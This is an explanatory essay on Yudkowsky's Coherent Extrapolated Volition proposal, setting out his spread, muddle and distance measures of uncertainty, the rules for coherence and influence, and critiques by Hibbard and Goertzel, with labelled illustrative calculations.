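# Spread, muddle and distance: Yudkowsky's measures of uncertainty in extrapolated volition

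## What do spread, muddle and distance measure?

Spread, muddle and distance are three measures of how far one can trust a prediction about what a person would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper is about what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky set aside the engineering problem of making such an AI keep its goal while it rewrites its own code. He thought the obvious choices of goal would end badly. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and programmers who listed moral principles would get some wrong and have no way to correct them.

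Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that the AI should predict what people would decide if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up farther together. It should then act where those predictions strongly agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, gives the case against simply acting on present wishes, which is that people as they are now are probably confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. But predictions about improved people can also go wrong in more than one way, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep track of these problems and become more cautious as they grew.

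### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky begins with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Several arguments support this use of "volition". Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. A helper who gave him box A and saw no problem would not really be helping him. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will later wish he had.

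Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a reference website, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, you find only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. Although people wouldn't normally call this extrapolating a mind, you imagined what your friend would ask for if they knew what you know about the refrigerator, and you acted on that.

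In a harder case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks him what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. Fred would need years of education, including answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those future selves. But some of his present wishes carry over directly, which can make his volition easy to predict even on unfamiliar topics. For example, he has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips.

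Spread, muddle and distance describe the output of the procedure that has to lead from Fred's present brain to Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic" and describes its workings as "something complicated". He warns that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

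### The three measures

Spread is unpredictability. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. There is spread if the best available forecast is that you have a 30% chance of wanting one. Yudkowsky names three possible reasons for such a forecast: quantum randomness, facts that are already settled but unknown to the forecaster, and computations too large to carry out. He counts all three as spread, although more information would help with the unknown facts and more computing power with some of the computations, while nothing would help with the quantum randomness.

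Yudkowsky gives no formula, but as an illustration, one could score a yes-or-no wish by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The score is 0 when the answer is certain, 0.21 for the banana, and a maximum of 0.25 at even odds.

Muddle measures self-contradiction. Suppose that if you got a banana tomorrow you would not want it, and that if you got none you would complain indignantly that you wanted one. We may be able to predict both reactions perfectly, but neither choice will suit you. Withholding a banana from someone with a 30% chance of wanting one will be right seven times in ten, while withholding it from you will be wrong every time.

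Fred is muddled if he adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, and would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. He is not muddled if he has merely guessed wrong. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This case also fits the definition, although Arbital does not use the word "muddle" there. Behavioural economists have produced circular preferences like these in experiments.

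Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to them as they are now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. Yudkowsky marks four points on the scale.

| Point on the scale | How the present person stands to the volition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is their actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree once someone explained it | Fred learns where the diamond is and wants box B |
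| Medium | They would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Fred gives up his wish to kill Steve |
| Long | They find it blankly incomprehensible | Remote future selves prize cheesecake for no reason anyone now can grasp |

Yudkowsky says that by long distance he does not mean "outrageous or annoying", and a Fred who is furious at a conclusion has presumably understood some of it. The scale does not account for how firm the steps are, though firmness is half of the definition. Fred might never be able to understand a conclusion that follows as strictly as a mathematical proof, and he might accept at once a conclusion that rests on a shaky guess about his character. Yudkowsky does not say which of them is farther away.

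The measures can vary separately. The 30% banana has spread, but no contradiction and hardly anything to explain. The banana that you reject when you get it and demand when you do not has muddle without spread, and little distance. Yudkowsky also supposes an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake. Its spread on the illustrative score is 0.16, less than the 0.21 of the 30% banana, so a wish that no living person could understand may be easier to predict than what someone will want to eat tomorrow. The measures are not fully independent, though. Where the steps of an extrapolation are weak, several outcomes will usually remain probable, and a single flaw then raises both distance and spread.

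### Uncertainty about people and disagreement between them

Spread measures uncertainty about what people would decide, not how much they would disagree. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition. Roughly one person in five would not agree, but the spread is very small because the split is predicted so precisely. Suppose instead (the example is not his) that there is an even chance that everyone would accept the proposition and an even chance that everyone would reject it. The spread would then be as large as possible, even though people would be unanimous in either case.

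A population can also be more predictable than its members. Yudkowsky hoped that the fine details of an individual might add only spread, while some wishes of a whole planet could be predicted with much greater statistical reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of everyone else. We would be quite unsure about any one of them, but among about 2,700 such people, the share who agree would fall between 78% and 82% with a probability of about 99%.

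The arithmetic depends heavily on people varying independently. But people who persuade one another tend to change in the same direction, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include their influence on one another. The real gain from large numbers would therefore be smaller than calculated, perhaps much smaller.

### Fred and Steve

After the boxes, where the mistake is about a fact, Yudkowsky describes a case in which Fred is mistaken about himself. Fred decides to murder Steve, and when questioned he says that Steve hurts other people and that somebody needs to stop him. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind, and stipulates what we find. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that celestial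 beings are a myth. The history of his mind shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the reasons he gives are rationalisations. If we extrapolate Fred as his hatred diminishes, he repudiates the plan and is horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, which he classes as a medium-distance volition. He would not murder Steve in any case, and is asking only whether doing so would count as helping Fred. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat the regret Fred would feel after shedding his hatred just as we treat his regret after opening the wrong box, and we would call the extrapolation short-distance.

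Fred's hatred, his beliefs, and the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion are the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in what people are used to. Distance therefore depends partly on the audience, and it can shrink as the audience learns, without any change in the volition.

The example is also an easy one, because Fred's moral belief, his hopes and his predicted growth all point the same way. If Fred took pride in his hatred and hoped to keep it, his volition would be much harder to extrapolate, since someone would have to decide which part of him may change the other. Arbital lists greater self-control among the directions of extrapolation and acknowledges that this leaves open which parts of the self should control which.

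### How the conditions of CEV move the measures

Each improvement that CEV imagines in people can change spread, muddle and distance. Knowing more is often the mildest improvement, as in the diamond example. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. That person would immediately understand why the simple method is better. But Yudkowsky also uses "faster" to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons, and the less the present person can understand of the result, the greater the distance.

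The wish to be a better person may also add considerable distance, and it can increase or reduce spread. It can increase spread if you have not settled what kind of person to become, since that uncertainty may carry into hundreds or millions of later decisions. It can reduce spread if, for example, you are unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

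Growing up farther together involves social interaction, which Yudkowsky thought was probably intractable for real-world prediction, though no more so than a single mind. He therefore spoke of calculating the spread over a range of possibilities, without promising that one definite answer exists.

The improvements can also build on one another. We can ask what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then ask that wiser Fred the same question. Yudkowsky allows such rounds as long as the procedure keeps track of the growing distance, because the extrapolation has to start from the person who exists now.

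### Wanting and deciding

Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" when he introduced them, and he expected to replace them with "more elegant first principles" when he had worked out more of the theory. They have no units, and he gives no rule for combining them. The later restatement on Arbital does not use them as named measures.

Yudkowsky had started from a tidier theory, in which each person has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. A rational agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. In *Constructing volition*, part of an exchange on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2003) defended a first approximation in which a person's decisions follow U(x)P(x|a) and their volition follows U(x)F(x|a). Here U(x) is the utility of outcome x, P(x|a) is the probability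 that the person assigns to x given action a, and F(x|a) is its true frequency. To use invented numbers, suppose the diamond is worth 1 to Fred and an empty box 0, and he thinks it 60% likely that the diamond is in box A, when it is actually in box B. Then A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4 in the calculation for his decision, while A gets 0 and B gets 1 in the calculation for his volition.

Wei Dai, another participant, objected that infinitely many pairs of utilities and probabilities would produce the same choices, so no objective method could separate what a person values from what they believe. Yudkowsky replied that he did not mean to work from choices alone. Suppose wheel A is one-tenth red and wheel B is nine-tenths red, and someone would rather have chocolate ice cream if A shows red than vanilla if B does. They might prefer vanilla and have odd beliefs about the wheels, but most of us would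 guess that they prefer chocolate, and examining the processing inside their head could settle it. The same inspection later reveals Fred's motive for killing Steve. Yudkowsky granted, however, that the formula was an idealisation, since human beings are not consistent enough to have a U(x).

Yudkowsky took this further in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, a message of 12 June 2004, soon after the CEV paper. "Collective volition" was the proposal's early name. In the message, he asks what extrapolated humankind would decide, and treats what it would want as a special case of that question. He points out that the original mathematics of expected utility derives wants from decisions. If a set of decisions obeys certain axioms of consistency, a utility function can summarise it. If the decisions break the axioms, no utility function can. In the muddled banana example, your reaction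 to getting a banana implies that it is worth less to you than no banana, while your reaction to going without implies that it is worth more, so no fixed pair of numbers fits both reactions.

Some decisions also concern the formalism itself, such as whether to maximise or settle for good enough, or whether to allow infinite utilities. Yudkowsky therefore proposed treating a human being as a process that outputs preferences, and expected utility as a "breakable abstraction" from that process. He wrote that he was not sure how to define such abstractions formally.

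## How do the three measures decide when the machine should act?

Spread, muddle and distance affect how much weight the AI gives to a predicted wish, and the combined weight of many people's wishes determines what it may do. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, provided those volitions are clear and predictable on the point in question and no strong disagreement counters them. He defines influence as anything the AI does in the service of goals on which volitions cohere. The more narrowly the AI would steer the future, the more coherence it needs before it acts.

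### What raises and lowers coherence

Coherence increases as more people actively agree and decreases as more people actively disagree. Indifferent people presumably don't affect it. Coherence also increases when people support a wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and muddled opposition reduces it less. Yudkowsky adds that countering coherence should be easier than creating it, which suggests that an objection should outweigh an equally strong endorsement.

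People need to be clear and predictable only about the matter on which they agree. For example, someone who contradicts himself about bananas can still count fully towards a consensus against filling the solar system with paperclips.

Coherence depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on how many people hold them, so it is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky imagines that 60% of humanity has a minor, muddled preference, and says that a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% might counter it. If each side's weight is the sum of its members' weights, each member of the minority must count at least six times as much as each member of the majority. To illustrate with invented numbers, we could score each preference from 0 to 1 for strength and for clarity, and multiply the two scores to get a person's weight. If the majority scores 0.3 for strength and 0.5 for clarity, each member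 has a weight of 0.15. If the minority scores 0.9 and 1, each member has a weight of 0.9. Out of every hundred people, each side then has a total weight of 9. If the majority's preference were fully clear, its total would be 18, twice the minority's.

In Yudkowsky's definition of coherence, muddle lowers a preference's weight; he calls the variables "quantitative, not qualitative". If the AI instead cleared up people's muddles before measuring how far they agree, there would be no muddled majority to weigh against the 10%, and no reason to discount muddled opposition. Imagining that people know more and think for longer may remove some contradictions, but any that remain still count against the preference.

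Giving weight to strength protects minorities who care a great deal about something. In Arbital's example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. Arbital compares this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" for handling uncertainty between moral theories, in which a party can use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most.

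A minority may also strongly want something terrible. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding this problem in Bostrom's original model, where the fallback if bargaining fails is that a randomly chosen party becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the fallback is a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, which averages −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to harm them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the fallback. Under the 2004 rules, the 1% would have less to threaten with, because the AI does not appoint a dictator when people disagree. A determined minority could still block a great deal, however.

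### Why a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes"

Yudkowsky pictures humanity's possible futures as a range that one can cut into narrow or wide slices. It takes less influence to keep humanity out of a narrow slice than to steer it into one. The narrower the slice to be avoided, the less consensus the AI needs, and the more distant the future selves whose warning it may heed. But it needs more consensus to steer humanity into a narrower slice. This makes sense because an AI that wrongly rules out one future leaves nearly all the others available, while one that wrongly steers humanity into a single future gives up all the others.

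Distance, muddle and spread all weaken the advice "do this" faster than they weaken the advice "don't do that". In Yudkowsky's words, the first procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

His example is the 80% chance, mentioned earlier, that our incomprehensible future selves would prize cheesecake. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Distant future selves should have a strong ability to warn us that we will regret something. The AI should apply a much higher standard before following a positive instruction from them that nobody can explain.

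These invented numbers show how such a rule could work. A "do" and a "don't" both start with a force of 0.8. Each step of distance multiplies the "do" by 0.3 and the "don't" by 0.8, and the AI ignores anything below 0.3.

| | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do" (encourage cheesecake) | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| "Don't" (don't destroy cheesecake) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

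After two steps, only the veto still counts. It would still count after four steps, at 0.33, but after five it would fall below the threshold, to 0.26. So even a veto can be too distant to count, at least with these numbers.

Enforcing a "don't" can require the AI to act, however. To protect cheesecakes, the AI has to stop anyone who wants to destroy one, and it cannot give that person a reason they would understand. This hardly matters for cheesecake, which few people want to destroy. But if the distant selves prized malaria mosquitoes, the veto would have just as much force, and people alive today would have a strong and very clear wish to ignore it.

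### Can vetoes add up to a command?

One obvious way around the asymmetry is to forbid every future but one. Suppose humanity has 1,000 possible futures, all equally wide, and extrapolated volitions object to 999 of them. Each objection concerns a narrow slice and so needs little consensus. But an AI that enforced all 999 objections would steer humanity into the remaining future with far less agreement than a direct command would need.

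Yudkowsky does not discuss this case, but his rule about narrow and wide slices partly answers it. The 999 futures form a very wide slice, and avoiding a wide slice takes more consensus than avoiding a narrow one. If, for illustration, the required level of agreement equals the share of futures the AI closes off, blocking one future requires 0.001 and blocking 999 requires 0.999. Steering humanity into the last future is the same action as blocking the other 999, so it correctly requires 0.999 too.

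This works only if the AI considers the combined effect of its vetoes. If it judged each one without regard to the others, including earlier ones, they could together amount to an unintended command. Different minorities might each block the future they most disliked and leave humanity with one that nobody had chosen. An AI that kept track of all its vetoes would require more agreement for each further one as the options shrank.

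Even then, the discounts for distance can bring the problem back. In the cheesecake calculation, a "do" loses 70% of its force at each step and a "don't" only 20%, so a bundle of vetoes would keep much more force than the equivalent command. To avoid this, the discount would have to depend on how much of the future an action closes off, however we describe the action. That requires a way to measure the width of a slice of the future. A future with cheesecake is one of two possibilities if we ask only about cheesecake, but billions if we list everything else that might vary. Yudkowsky offers no such measure, so his rule only suggests an answer.

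### What the AI does when it is unsure

Spread can be high because the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made. In that case, Yudkowsky says the AI should leave options open and wait. Acting on the most likely outcome would make the decision for them. He also writes on the Alignment Forum that where an extrapolation has several "attractors", or stable endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not try to choose between them. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would agree that they don't want to be eaten by a paperclip-making AI, but people would disagree about pizza toppings. A well-designed AI would prevent people from being eaten and would not interfere with their choice of toppings.

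Waiting doesn't help in an emergency, and Yudkowsky guessed that people would then want the AI to satisfice, meaning to find something good enough instead of looking for the best. It would choose an action acceptable across the whole range of things humanity might turn out to want. As an invented example, suppose there are three such possibilities, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Action A scores 10 in the first case and 0 in the others, while action B scores 4 in all three. A has the higher average, 5 against 4, so a maximiser would choose it. If anything above 3 is good enough, a satisficer would choose B, because it is acceptable in all three cases.

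Yudkowsky described this role as "emergency first aid" for civilisation, in which the AI would not do humanity's work or decide its future. This role also allows the extrapolation to be fairly crude, because the AI needs to predict only a limited set of actions on which most possibilities agree. He accepted that the result might not be any individual's best decision, or even what a real, grown-up humanity would have voted for.

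Sometimes there may be no acceptable action. Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos, and when there is too much of it, a young AI should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. He calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no", since humanity may want nothing coherent. For example, he supposes that human judgement relies on hidden powers of carbon atoms that silicon cannot match. The AI would then find that it could not predict people's moral judgements, and the project would fail early and harmlessly.

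Yudkowsky does not list distance among the sources of chaos. A conclusion that nobody alive could understand would be a weaker reason to act, but it would not by itself make the AI stop.

The safeguard depends on the AI detecting its own confusion. An extrapolation that is wrong but confident and consistent has little spread or muddle, so it will not trigger a shutdown. Such an error might arise because a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, so the AI may have to use simpler models, which Yudkowsky worried could bias the results systematically. Even a safe shutdown would leave humanity exposed to any dangerous AIs that other people were building. Yudkowsky thought people were building them, and that humanity was on course for destruction by some careless project.

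### Who sets the required level of agreement?

The programmers have to choose how much agreement is enough for the AI to act. Extrapolated humanity cannot set this level on the first run, because the AI needs a level before it can work out what extrapolated humanity has agreed on. If the programmers set it too high, a small minority who believe that death is good for people could block life extension for everyone. If they set it too low, 99% of people could agree to harm the other 1%, and the AI would act on that agreement.

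The asymmetry between yes and no helps somewhat with the second danger, because the 1% would object strongly and clearly, and objections are supposed to count for more. But if each side's weights are simply added up, each objector would need 99 times the weight of each person on the other side. The asymmetry helps even less with life extension, because both sides can phrase their wish as a "don't", either "don't let people die" or "don't abolish death".

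Yudkowsky answers problems of this kind with renormalization, in which the procedure works out what procedure people would want and rewrites itself to match. He thought that programmers should aim for perfection but did not need to achieve it, since a satisfactory first version could find a better one. He explained on the SL4 mailing list that the AI would approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide, which might include changing the procedure or writing something other than an AI. A badly chosen threshold would then matter only until people replaced it.

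But the extrapolated people have to meet the old threshold to replace it. Suppose the programmers require 99% agreement, and 95% of extrapolated people would prefer a threshold of 80%. The change fails, and will keep failing in later rounds unless more people come to support it. Now suppose the programmers require only 51%. A majority of 55% could adopt a new procedure that extrapolates only themselves, leaving the other 45% with no say in the next round. Renormalization can correct a threshold that is somewhat wrong, but a badly wrong one may prevent the correction or let the majority exclude the people who would have asked for it.

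Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He called it "a real possibility" that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%. This is troubling because elsewhere in the paper he suggested that a reliable prediction of about 80% agreement might be enough for writing the procedure's successor. He refused to add a rule to protect the minority because he thought extra rules would add chances of error and might exclude something wiser than he could foresee. He would allow only a yes-or-no check on the final result. He also admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and said he would accept any of them that turned out to be a good place to live.

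### Yudkowsky's revision

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the coherence and influence rules two days after writing the paper, and added the revision to it. He had been confusing two uses of CEV. One is as an initial dynamic, meant to find out what solution people want. The other is as what he called a "Nice Place to Live", a pleasant future society that people might or might not choose.

Such a society would need additional rules, which he called auxiliary dynamics. For example, the AI might establish background rules that work like laws of nature, few and simple enough for people to learn them all, and leave the details of individual lives alone. Yudkowsky did not want to put rules like these into the initial dynamic because they are complicated, they are guesses about what people would want, and they are often harder to remove than to add. He now decided that the rules about coherence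 and influence belonged in the same category.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI that balanced the weight of every side would produce something like a political settlement. He thought he would like to live in a world that required compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. If those required compromise too, people who wanted to get rid of compromise would have to compromise on how to do it, and would almost never succeed. He therefore suggested that "a sufficiently strong win" might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The first version could still include the coherence and influence rules, but only if they did not make it too hard to move to something better.

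This would help the 95% who could not reach a threshold of 99%, but it gives less protection to a minority that a majority wants to exclude. Yudkowsky did not withdraw the instruction to stop instead of guessing, and he repeated it in the paper's closing answers to questions. But replacing the whole procedure could be one of the most consequential things the AI ever does, and the original rules would have required a very high level of agreement to approve it. Yudkowsky did not say how strong a win the new rules would require.

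## What if people's extrapolated wishes scatter or contradict themselves?

The rules for coherence and influence only help if people's extrapolated volitions agree about something. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005; SIAI was the Singularity Institute), Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist with his own proposal for safe AI, doubted that they would. He pointed out that a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them. Since even the laws of physics are unsettled, he found it hard to imagine the prediction converging, however powerful the AI was.

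Yudkowsky had already accepted that the forecast would be a distribution. The disagreement is about how much the possible outcomes must have in common. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. Humanity wants a different form of government in each, but in nine it wants a cure for some plague. No complete set of wishes holds in all ten, yet the AI can be 90% confident about the cure. Yudkowsky guessed that volitions were more likely to converge when the need was more obvious. Unsettled physics matters only for wishes that depend on it. A new theory of gravity might change what people want to do with distant galaxies, but they would presumably still want the cure.

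Yudkowsky conceded that enough spread would defeat CEV, because one could no longer say what humanity wanted, even in an emergency. Hibbard thought this was the likely result, and that the theory would then have no real effect on the future, since other groups would go on building AI. He preferred an AI that learns to recognise human happiness and unhappiness and works for long-term happiness, in continual contact with people. Such an AI would not have to compute a volition in advance, but it would still have to forecast what will make people happy, and someone would have to choose the formula that combines everyone's happiness.

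### Which environments count?

A few months before Hibbard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different problem on the SL4 mailing list, in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005). Superhumanly intelligent minds might tend to settle into one of N "attractors", where N is much smaller than the number of people. A person's path might also depend quite sensitively on their environment, so that the same person could end up in more than one. Goertzel claimed only that nobody knew these suppositions were false. If both are true, one could choose the attractor that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible environments. He was not at all comfortable with deciding humanity's future that way.

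Yudkowsky gives an example of this kind of dependence, though for another purpose. Nothing in a six-month-old baby's mind guarantees that the baby will become an ordinary adult. Its genes and parents make that happen, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might arrive at a strange super-infant instead.

To calculate Goertzel's average, someone has to choose the environments and their weights, and the spread depends on that choice. Suppose Fred has a 90% chance of reaching attractor X if he grows wiser in a small village, and a 20% chance if he grows wiser in a competitive city. In both places, he reaches Y if he doesn't reach X. The last column again uses p(1 − p) as an illustrative score for spread.

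| Weight given to the village | Chance that Fred reaches X | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.18 |

The facts about Fred are the same in every row, but he probably ends up in Y in the first row and in X in the other two. We can wait until tomorrow to see whether Fred wants a banana, but the extrapolated Fred will never grow up in either place, so we can't learn the right weights by observation.

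Yudkowsky wanted to set up the question so that approximating its answer would be a matter of simple fact. He suggested giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, or seeing what they would believe after growing up for fifty years. But someone still has to specify where they spend the fifty years. He thought people's volitions might help by rejecting some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television. This works if present-day Fred has a view about which influences to trust, but not if he has none and would come to approve of villages in X and cities in Y.

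For some wishes, the choice of weights barely matters. If Fred would object to becoming paperclips with 97% probability after the village and 95% after the city, any weighted average is between 95% and 97%. An AI that gave only emergency aid could restrict itself to wishes like this one. Somebody would still have to rule out environments in which, for example, a cult brainwashes Fred.

Goertzel also considered what a Last Judge should do on learning that both suppositions were true. In Yudkowsky's paper, a Last Judge is a person who may look at the extrapolated outcome once and answer only yes or no. The judge could call off the project, or could exceed that role and divide the universe into N parts, giving each attractor resources in proportion to the chance that a random mind in a random environment would end up there. But perhaps the minds at none of the attractors would want this division,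 or only those at the judge's own attractor would, and that attractor might have a weight of just 3.2%. Goertzel concluded that the matter was too subtle for a yes-or-no answer.

Goertzel's alternative keeps living people involved. Humanity builds an extrapolator, runs it and collectively studies the result. A second extrapolator then starts from humanity as it is after that study, and the cycle repeats. Once successive results have largely agreed for a few rounds, people can begin to trust them. A perfect first extrapolator would make the later rounds redundant, but Goertzel expected the first one to rely on many approximations. The procedure also narrows the choice of environments, since it covers only futures in which people build these machines and study their output.

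The rounds might agree, though, only because people who have studied a confident forecast of their own wiser opinions adopt it. The next extrapolation would then match the first even if the first was wrong. Or people might reject every forecast, and the results would never settle. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that even showing people the AI's reasoning would hurt them. He thought they should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they might one day ask their volition a question and learn that asking it was the only method they had left. Goertzel offered his idea mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement", and thought accurate extrapolators would be far harder to build than superhuman AI.

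### Moods and the order of arguments

Even in a single environment, one person's reflection might end in different places. Critics of CEV have argued since 2008 that small accidents, such as the order in which someone hears arguments or their mood at the time, could decide the result. If Fred first hears a good argument for putting liberty above everything else, he may then distrust an argument for equality that he would have accepted if he had heard it first. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. More knowledge doesn't obviously help, because Fred has to learn it in some order too.

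One reply is that Fred would learn about the effect itself. Most people would not like their values to depend on the order of a reading list, so a better-informed Fred would keep reflecting until he found stable values. But each order might still lead him to a different set of stable values. To rule that out, Freds who had heard the arguments in different orders would have to be able to persuade one another.

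Some defenders of CEV guess that extrapolation is fairly stable at first. If Fred were twice as intelligent and thought for ten times as long with ten times as much information, he might move in much the same direction whatever the details, even if further extrapolation led to no single limit. These defenders compare this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows at the bottom. A ball will roll into the valley from anywhere on the slopes, and small accidents affect only which hollow it ends up in. If human values are like this, the AI should extrapolate moderately and look for something good enough. But the analogy doesn't show whether human values have that shape.

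One can also accept that such accidents happen but deny that they matter much. Imagine 1,000 copies of a thoughtful person who live together comfortably and discuss what the AI should do until a large majority supports a plan. Slightly different starting points might lead them to very different plans, but we might be quite happy with any plan they were likely to adopt.

Spread is a poor guide when people's extrapolated wishes scatter, because it depends on how probable the outcomes are and ignores how good they are. An even chance of two excellent futures has the same spread as an even chance of an excellent future and a terrible one. Satisficing helps, but Yudkowsky's instruction to stop when there is too much chaos makes no exception for cases where all the outcomes are good.

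### Why Yudkowsky expected some agreement

Yudkowsky hoped that a population would be easier to predict than a person, but it may not be if the order in which arguments happen to spread affects everyone together. Suppose 80% of humanity would accept a proposition if one famous argument spread first, 30% would if a rival argument did, and each is equally likely to spread first. The forecast is then "either 80% or 30%", and a larger population wouldn't narrow it.

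He also had reasons to think extrapolated people would disagree less than present people do. Some people disagree because they have guessed differently about facts, and knowing more would correct that. Some have reasoned badly, and thinking faster would help. Others act on impulses that would matter less in the people they wish they were, or make decisions they would not want their volition to include. In an example from Arbital, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations could change their mind. Someone else wants to outlaw green shoes and believes their motives are good. If they saw a printout of their emotions that showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, they would reconsider.

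Yudkowsky thought that love adds up across people but hatred does not. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their wishes cancel out. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser. This is a good reason to expect kind wishes to cohere where people have them, but we can't infer from it how many people would become more like Gandhi. Yudkowsky thought that most people probably want to be better, but he was relying on intuition and called this "worthless reasoning".

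Moral disagreements may not be like factual ones. Arbital compares CEV to an agreement between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but trust experiments to settle it. The electron has one mass, so good experiments should lead them to the same answer. The article concedes that people probably don't all embody the same moral question. If so, they might still accept CEV as a fair procedure before they know the result, but knowledge and reflection would not remove all their disagreements.

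### When the extrapolation finds no agreement

Yudkowsky did not want the AI to force an answer where there is none, because answering an easier question instead would defeat the project's purpose. But he would let it try more than one plausible definition of "want", vary how far it extrapolated, and run the steps of the calculation in two different orders. It would look only for coherence, and would accept an adequate result instead of searching for the most coherent one. A Last Judge would then check that the answer made sense. If nothing worked, CEV would fail.

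He kept this search small because a large one would give too much influence to whoever was searching. If the programmers rejected the outcome of CEV and started again with a different group of minds, he would allow them about three tries. He said flipping through many solutions would be like gerrymandering. Arbital adds that after a dozen tries, the definition that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. If, for illustration, every definition were faulty and each had an independent 10% chance of passing inspection, the chance that at least one passed would be 27% after three tries and 72% after twelve.

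On Arbital, Yudkowsky is less ready than in the 2004 paper to accept that humanity might want nothing coherent. He suggests that if volitions cohere on nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to define a volition. His argument starts from what it means to help a group. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring one they both like. If there isn't one, you could bring a juice that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide who wins. You should not bring poisoned juice or decide that helping is impossible.

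This is convincing about poison, but a helper hardly needs to extrapolate anyone's volition to know that people don't want to drink it. The argument gives much less reason to expect agreement on larger questions, such as how a civilisation should be run. And if we treat every incoherent result as a sign of a bad definition, no result could persuade us that humanity has no coherent wishes. Arbital does allow that humanity might have none, and says that we would then need an entirely different notion of helping.

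### Circular preferences

Arbital takes the same approach to muddle within one person, such as the pizza eater mentioned earlier, whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms run in a circle. Experimenters can produce such a circle by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. If the pizza eater starts with a mushroom slice and will pay a cent for any swap they prefer, they will move to pineapple, then to onions, and then back to mushrooms, ending up with the same slice and three cents less.

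Arbital suggests several ways to help. You could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person picks. You could work out from their brain chemistry which they would enjoy most. You could let them choose for themselves and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, since they definitely care about that. Or, with enough brainpower, you could predict what they would ask you to do after learning about circular preferences, including their own. If the prediction varied wildly with how you explained it, you could use one of the other methods.

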